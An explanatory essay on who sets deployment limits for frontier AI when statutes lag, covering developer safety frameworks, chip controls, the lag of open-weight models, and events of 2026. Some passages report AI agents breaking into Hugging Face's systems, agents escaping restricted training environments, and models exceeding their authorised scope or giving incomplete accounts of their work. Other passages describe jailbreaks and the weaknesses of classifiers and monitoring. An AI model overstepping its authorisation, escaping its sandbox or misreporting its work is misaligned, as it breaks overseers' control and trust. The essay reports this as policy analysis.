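# Who decides how frontier AI is deployed when law lags behind capability

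## What is a deployment boundary, and why does law fall behind?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers. Several laws define frontier developers by the computing power they use for training and by their annual revenue. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether inside the company, to chosen partners or to the public. A deployment boundary is any limit on deployment, such as holding back a model, not selling in a particular country, having the model refuse certain kinds of requests, or taking an old version offline on a set date.

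Statutes written for frontier models are new, and the models change every few months, so someone usually has to set deployment boundaries before a legislature does.

### Four decisions

A deployment boundary consists of four decisions: release (whether to launch), access (for whom), use (for which purposes) and withdrawal (when to take the model back). An invented example helps show who makes each decision. A developer called Larkfield has a new model, Heron, that writes software well. The same skill makes it good at finding security holes in other people's software.

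Heron's first release happens when Larkfield's own engineers start using the model at work, so outsiders will not notice it. At that point, only the head of safety, the chief executive and the board can say no. If Larkfield has published a safety framework, which ties capability thresholds to required safeguards, the head of safety can cite it, though the company can also rewrite it. Before the public launch, the cloud company that rents Larkfield its computers could also decline to run Heron. A government could forbid the launch if a statute gave it that power, or it could simply ask Larkfield not to go ahead.

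Larkfield then decides who gets access, selling Heron to vetted security firms first and to everyone else later. It can close accounts, and so can the cloud platforms that resell Heron to their own customers. An export-control authority may be able to bar buyers abroad. A buyer can also set a boundary for itself, as when a bank's risk department rejects Heron.

Larkfield limits how customers use Heron through a usage policy that forbids attacks on systems they do not own. It enforces the policy through its contract and through safeguards such as classifiers, which are small models that screen requests and block some of them. Customers who build products on Heron can add their own limits, and a court can forbid a particular use once someone complains. A large enough customer, such as a government, can also demand fewer limits.

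Larkfield can withdraw Heron in an afternoon by switching it off on its own servers, though its contracts may not allow this and customers whose products depend on Heron will object. A court or regulator with the right power could also order the withdrawal. If Larkfield had released Heron as an open-weight model, by publishing its parameters, the decision to release would have permanently settled the other three decisions, because anyone with a copy could keep running the model and nobody could withdraw it.

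### Telling who had authority

"Could say no" can refer to legal or de facto authority. Legal authority is power the law grants or will enforce. De facto authority is the ability to make a decision hold in practice, whether or not the law grants it. Larkfield's cloud company has no statutory role in AI safety, yet Heron may not launch without its servers.

In the European Union, legal duties took effect before the regulator could enforce them. The AI Act put duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models, in August 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. For that year the duties were legally binding, but compliance was largely up to the companies.

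So the existence of a rule does not settle who decided. Four questions get closer:

- Who could have refused?
- Did the refusal hold?
- What did it cost the party that refused?
- Who could have overruled it?

Suppose Larkfield's head of safety will not sign off on Heron and the chief executive launches it anyway. She could refuse, but her refusal did not stop the launch. Now suppose the board backs her and delays the launch by six weeks, during which a rival takes two of Larkfield's largest customers. Because this refusal took effect even though it lost the company business, it is much better evidence of authority than a decision to hold back a product nobody wanted to buy.

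The test only works when there is a refusal to examine. A developer that expects a regulator to object may never propose the launch, in which case the regulator has shaped the outcome without leaving any evidence.

### The pacing problem

The standard explanation for why so few of these refusals come from statutes is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, sets out the argument in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011).

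He argues in part that legislators write laws as if conditions won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set escalating duties for states with dirty air and scaled them to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the schedule of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and work to repair the scheme followed.

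Marchant also thinks the institutions are getting slower. Legislatures rarely act on a subject, often do so only after a disaster, and may not return to it for decades. Agencies must do more and more analysis before issuing a rule, a trend that administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and take years to decide a case. In the Microsoft antitrust litigation, a US appeals court complained that it was judging conduct six years old, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

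Law that falls behind can be too strict as well as too lax. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not fix the law until 1996. Marchant also concedes exceptions to his thesis. An early rule can lock in an inferior technology, and American juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before adequate data existed. His proposed remedies include sunset clauses, mandatory periodic reviews, independent commissions and self-regulation under an agency's supervision, though he admits that the last raises doubts about accountability.

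Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, rejects the idea that law falls behind technology as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently and society adjusts to it. Her best example is the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it, but Canada's Supreme Court refused one under almost identical statutory wording. Since the technology was the same in both countries, it cannot have dictated the law. The legal scholar Ryan Calo similarly argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* that technology confuses lawmakers because it seems inevitable when it is contingent.

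This seems right about what law can do, but it is a weaker reply about timing, because the Canadian ruling came in 2002, fourteen years after the American patent.

### The EU's timetable against the models'

The AI Act gives a rough measure of the gap. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026. That is a little over 63 months from proposal to enforcement. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amending package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

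The usual measure of what models can do comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the figures on a larger set of tasks. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. A forum post on METR's data, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024, it grew about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months, according to the same post.

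Growth over the 63 months comes to about twelve doublings, or roughly 4,000 times, using the slower pace up to the end of 2023 and the four-month pace afterwards. Applying the four-month pace to the whole period would give nearly sixteen doublings, or about 55,000 times, which is too high because that pace only describes the period since 2024. Even the slower pace throughout gives a factor of more than 300. At the current rate, the single year in which the duties applied without enforcement covers three doublings, enough to go from a task that takes a person one hour to one that takes a full working day.

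These numbers do not show how far behind law is, and the measure itself has problems. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so few are long enough to test the newest models. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. The tracker also omits some models. The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

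The larger problem is that most law isn't about task length. Regulators often care about the one run in ten thousand that goes badly wrong, and a 50% success rate contains little information about such rare failures. A model with a very short horizon can also do serious harm, for example by generating a fake nude photograph in seconds. Many rules still work as models improve. A duty to report serious accidents suits a model that works for ten minutes as well as one that works for ten days. But rules that contain numbers, like the ozone limit, tend to become outdated, and some AI laws rely on numbers such as training compute thresholds.

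### Collingridge's dilemma

A faster legislature would help less than one might hope, for a reason the British historian of science David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that they exist or are coming and being able to change the technology, and these conditions tend not to hold at the same time. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly explains that nobody knows enough about the harms early on to regulate well, because the effects only become evident as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and by then the technology is hard to change.

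Before Heron's launch, nobody can say which security holes attackers will use it to find. A year later the evidence exists, but ten thousand businesses already run on Heron. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that stay easy to correct. A model on Larkfield's servers does fairly well by that standard, while an open-weight model does very badly.

One objection is that the dilemma assumes a controller outside the technology who waits for its effects before stepping in. The people who build a technology shape it throughout its development, and they can look for harms before launch. Pre-release evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards to find these harms early, but it can reveal only some of them because testers cannot try everything that millions of users will.

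The objection also shifts the difficulty to responsibility and accountability, which Genus and Stirling emphasize in their rereading of Collingridge, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the weeks before launch, Larkfield does have both the best available knowledge of Heron and the power to change it, but most of the people affected have no say in what the company does.

### Lessig's four constraints

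Statutes are only one of the limits on what Larkfield does. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), as quoted in *What things regulate?*, that "the law, social norms, the market, and architecture" regulate behaviour. He drew the regulated person as a dot with all four pressing on it, and added that each can support or oppose the others. Architecture means how a thing is built. A classifier that blocks a request is architecture in this sense, because it makes the request fail instead of leaving the user to disobey a rule and pay a fine.

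The market constrains Larkfield through a rival's launch date, and norms constrain it through what its researchers are willing to put their names to. Architecture is mostly a constraint that Larkfield imposes on others. Heron's users face all four constraints, and Larkfield built the architecture and wrote most of the contract. So when there is no statute, users are still regulated, largely by the developer.

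Judge Frank Easterbrook objected to this style of thinking before Lessig's book came out. As Lessig recounts in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "Law of the Horse". People sell horses and get kicked by them, but contract and tort law already cover both. On this view, a special theory for each new technology only causes confusion.

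### General law applies from the first day

The same objection is now the main reply to the claim that AI develops in a legal vacuum. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the common law's general-purpose tools already cover AI. When elevators were new, courts handled accidents with the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed statutes that became outdated, including a Minnesota law that required licensed elevator attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

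Dickinson applies the same reasoning to defamation by chatbot. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required that a human compose the words. Dickinson argues that a developer is liable if a defective design produced the false statement, or if the developer learned of the statement and kept publishing it despite being able to correct it. He also warns that the largest technology companies tend to shape the laws meant to restrain them, so a new AI law might take less authority from developers than its sponsors expect.

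Other general law applies to Heron just as early. Larkfield's contract binds each customer from the day of signing, consumer protection law forbids lying to buyers about what Heron can do, and export controls may apply. Similarly, the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in January 2026, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act against a general-purpose model. Help Net Security reports that the investigation came after manipulated sexual images linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform.

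General law therefore still applies when AI statutes lag, but how much it can do depends on the harm. Dickinson grants that fault is hard to assign when, for example, a self-driving car swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and the cause could be a coding choice, the training data or an unforeseen interaction between subsystems. He trusts courts to work this out case by case, but that takes years, which is the delay Marchant and colleagues worry about. The prospect of a lawsuit does deter Larkfield in advance, since its lawyers can anticipate one. But it deters best when the victim is identifiable, the cause provable and the damages within what Larkfield could pay. If an anonymous customer uses Heron to shut down a hospital network, all three are in doubt. These bodies of law also generally do not require Larkfield to get permission before it launches, except for export control, where an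 official may require a licence before anything ships.

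## How few organisations control frontier systems?

Very few companies are in Larkfield's position. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores each model on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. By its figures, OpenAI's models set 13 of the 18 overall records between March 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic's set three and Google's set two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September 2026, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 taking it in November.

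Epoch AI builds the index by comparing models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Some records were set by margins too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus, for example, beat GPT-4 by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

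The other developers trail by months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores 157. The record had passed that score in March. Grok 4.5 from xAI and Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta came out the same month and score 154, which the record had passed the previous December. A second index, from Artificial Analysis, shows slightly more developers near the top. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied on it at 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither index covers models that developers only run internally.

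No single company controls the frontier. By Globaia's count, the record has changed hands 12 times, but only among the same three companies.

### From training cost to an off switch

The first reason is the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that training would take a single chip about 40,000 years, or 100,000 chips about five months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $700 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, so the cost of entry will keep rising unless computing gets cheaper at the same rate.

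A company with the money still needs the chips and the electricity. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of that is for AI, but few other companies could match even a tenth of it. The largest operating AI data centre is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is enough to power well over half a million H100 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. Yet xAI has never held the record on the capabilities index, so a huge data centre is not enough by itself.

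Training produces a file of parameters, called weights. A closed developer keeps that file on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests through an interface without ever holding the file. Because each request comes from an identified account, the developer can cut off one customer, block one kind of request or close the interface altogether within minutes. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apologised to customers for the disruption, and later made both models available again. During the suspension, customers who had built products on either model had to wait or switch to another model.

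All of this depends on nobody stealing the file. It also depends on the developer's suppliers.

### The companies beneath the developers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers buy, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out data centres full of these chips. Each of these suppliers could refuse to deal with a developer.

If Nvidia refused to supply Larkfield promptly, it could delay next year's chips and hurt the successor to Heron. Heron itself would be unaffected because it runs on chips that somebody has already bought. If Larkfield rents its servers, the cloud provider could stop Heron the same day, provided the contract allows it. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler, which was offline for about a month before it found another host. A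 frontier developer would find it harder to move, since few other hosts have 100,000 spare chips.

Cutting off a frontier developer would cost a cloud provider far more than cutting off Parler, which was a minor customer. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so a provider that cut off its developer would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment. Google also designs its own chips, owns its data centres and trains its own models, so the only company that could withhold much from it is the one that manufactures its chips.

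So the cloud providers have a lot of de facto authority but strong reasons not to use it. A government could order them to act, and the US government has gone furthest with this kind of intervention in chips.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed under the limits, and a year later the Bureau tightened the limits to cover those too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, and to the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before companies had to comply.

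Since then the US government has loosened the policy on China. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau moved chips of that class from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Sales are still not dependable, and in August 2026 Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for the following quarter with none from data centres in China, HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. The Chinese government can also refuse the chips, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying the H20, an earlier chip Nvidia had designed for them.

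A chip licence approves only a sale of hardware. It does not control whether an American developer launches a model or which customers the developer sells to, and the original rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre abroad.

It is also hard to tell how much chip controls slow Chinese developers down. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, with about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is also speculative. The two models score almost the same on the capabilities index, but V4-Pro arrived more than eight months later. Perhaps DeepSeek would have closed that gap sooner with more chips. Either way, matching last year's frontier takes much less hardware than reaching it did, and chip controls are weakest at preventing developers from catching up in this way.

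### How far behind are open-weight models?

V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. The control described so far covers only closed models, so it matters how long a capability remains exclusive to them.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

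The four-month lag is better read as the time until an open-weight model is hard to tell apart from an earlier leader, which is a generous definition of catching up. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a rough estimate of the lag is about seven months.

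Open-weight models may lag closed ones by even more than six months. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which an index of released models misses.

For Heron, the relevant number is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or reverse-engineering one, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

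The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the task results because there are fewer networks than tasks, and because a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

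The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, but its narrowing since then may not continue. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly behind the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. The Decoder reported an earlier estimate by Lyptus Research of about 5.7 months, based on a different set of tasks.

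Around half a year seems a fair summary for cyber, with real doubt about whether it will hold.

### What withholding a capability buys

Suppose Larkfield sells Heron only to vetted security firms, a form of staged access. On these estimates, someone will publish an open-weight model that finds security holes roughly as well about six months after Heron first appears. Once Larkfield chooses to start its restriction, other companies largely determine how long it matters. Keeping Heron from most customers might slow open-weight developers a little, because they sometimes train on the outputs of closed models.

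AISI describes the six-month gap as time for defenders to prepare, and it is valuable if they use it. They may need it badly. Firefox's developers, for example, publish a security fix in the source code before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to study the fix and work out the vulnerability. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter gains little from a six-month head start unless it changes how it works.

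Once the open-weight model is out, Z.ai has no good way to control its use. It cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, and it cannot cut users off by closing their accounts because they don't need accounts to run the model. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often train it to stop refusing. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's refusals without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

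Scarce computing power also does little to stop attackers from running models that have already been trained. Training a frontier model takes a data centre that satellites can photograph, but an attacker can afford to run last year's model. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Is concentration good for oversight?

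Frontier AI is practical to supervise because so few companies develop it. A regulator that wanted to examine every frontier model before launch would have to deal with three companies today, or perhaps half a dozen to be safe. The companies cannot hide their data centres, and they have so few suppliers that a government could act through those suppliers if a developer refused to cooperate.

Supervising three American companies would give a government a say over only the newest capabilities. In Heron's case that would last about half a year, after which companies in another country offer much the same skill. The US government's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

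The case against concentration is about who holds power in the meantime. If Larkfield picks forty security firms to receive Heron, it also decides that every hospital and water utility must wait. Larkfield's executives are unelected, and those who wait cannot remove them. Government supervision would not necessarily fix this. With so few companies, a government that could direct all of them would control the country's access to the best models, and might use that control for purposes other than safety.

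Some people see open-weight models as the remedy. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls the argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He seems to be right about cybersecurity, at least while installing fixes takes longer than exploiting the flaws. His objection is a weaker answer to the worry that a few companies hold too much power. No provider can alter or withdraw an open-weight model that a business runs itself, though this also means that nobody can recall one from a criminal.

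## How do developers decide what to release and to whom?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and all three follow roughly the same sequence. Staff test a new model for dangerous skills, compare the results with thresholds, choose safeguards and ask senior people to approve the launch. The company then picks which customers get which version and monitors how they use it. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

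### Tests and thresholds

Larkfield might start by giving Heron a few hundred programs with known flaws and counting how many it can break into. A high score is good evidence that Heron has the skill, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

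The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). In each area, OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses similar thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, including one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Its testers also watch for lower alert thresholds, to give the company time to prepare.

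Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists who can design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

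Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple their computing power and also triple the efficiency of their methods, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two years of progress in one year would then be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the doubling test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research while other causes slow it down by as much, since the overall pace stays level. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that Claude could do a large share of the research without triggering the test.

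Release decisions require judgement because the evidence rarely settles them. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, it conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

### Safeguards and sign-off

A company can still launch a model that crosses a threshold, but it must have safeguards, and the frameworks are vague about how good these must be. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critique of the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases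 for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for similar documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases of the kind used in aviation as an aspiration.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed. The officer has more formal power than Larkfield's head of safety, whose refusal the chief executive could ignore, but Anthropic's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review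 the plan.

OpenAI has added steps since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The reviews before employee use matter because outsiders can't see the decision to allow it, but OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review the conclusions.

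The people who do this work are less secure in their roles than the formal process suggests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The day after the report, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, it rated a model Critical for the first time, under the rules it had already decided to replace.

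### Two ways of restricting access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and defenders needed time to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools.

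Anthropic restricted its most capable model because of the risk of cyberattacks, which none of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy covers. This is evidence that a company can be more cautious than its own rules require. But the policy would also have allowed Anthropic to release the model without those restrictions.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models generally trail frontier models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, defenders outside Glasswing had little time left by October before open-weight models caught up.

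On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

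Two days later OpenAI began the launch anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for security work.

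Anthropic restricted its whole model, while OpenAI sold Astra widely and restricted one set of its skills. OpenAI's method lets far more people benefit from Astra's other abilities, and it earns more money. But it relies on technical safeguards that must withstand a very large number of users, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a way around them. With Anthropic's Glasswing, the main risk was that one of several dozen known organisations would misuse its access or lose control of it.

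### How a company enforces a limit on use

Larkfield's contract with each customer bans attacks on other people's systems and gives the company the right to close accounts and sue. Established businesses will usually comply because they have a lot to lose from a breach, but the contract won't deter a criminal using a stolen credit card. The largest customers can also bargain over the terms, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

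Account checks keep some of these people out. Larkfield can verify who a customer is and what the organisation does before it unlocks Heron's stronger functions. But it can't tell from these checks what a vetted firm's employees will do later, or whether someone has stolen their passwords.

Larkfield can also train Heron to refuse requests, including kinds that nobody thought to list in advance. But the model has to judge from the text it receives, and "Find a way into this server" looks the same whether or not the customer owns the server. People also find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to do what it normally refuses. Developers cannot yet train a model to behave exactly as they intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in October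 2026 and acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow it.

A classifier gives Larkfield a second chance to catch a bad request. It can screen Heron's answers as well as the requests, and an attacker has to get past both models. Larkfield can update the classifier for a new jailbreak without retraining Heron. In the design Anthropic described in 2024, the classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. Classifiers have trouble detecting harmful work that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces. Making them stricter also blocks more of the legitimate security researchers who are Heron's best customers.

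Monitoring after launch can catch some attacks that are split across many requests, because it covers those requests together. Anthropic planned to have an inexpensive model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one, with human reviewers for hard cases. This takes time, so the first attack may succeed before anyone closes the account. None of these measures helps once someone has stolen the model's weights.

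### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own work several times over safety. After the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold to gather more evidence about how its models behaved, and restarted it on 28 August.

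OpenAI says tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The second pause began in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut its training environments off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. In late October, METR and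 Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. They said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decision to problems in internal tests. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra partly on a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6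 Astra never did so, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

OpenAI did not reverse the decision on GPT-6.1, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra. The successor is also more capable in some risky areas. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, and that it is rated Critical for cyber.

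These refusals are evidence of authority because they held even though they cost OpenAI money while its rivals kept working. But management was restricting its own actions. The episodes do not show what would have happened if the safety staff had wanted to stop and the chief executive had not, or if the repairs had taken a year.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The company summarised this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

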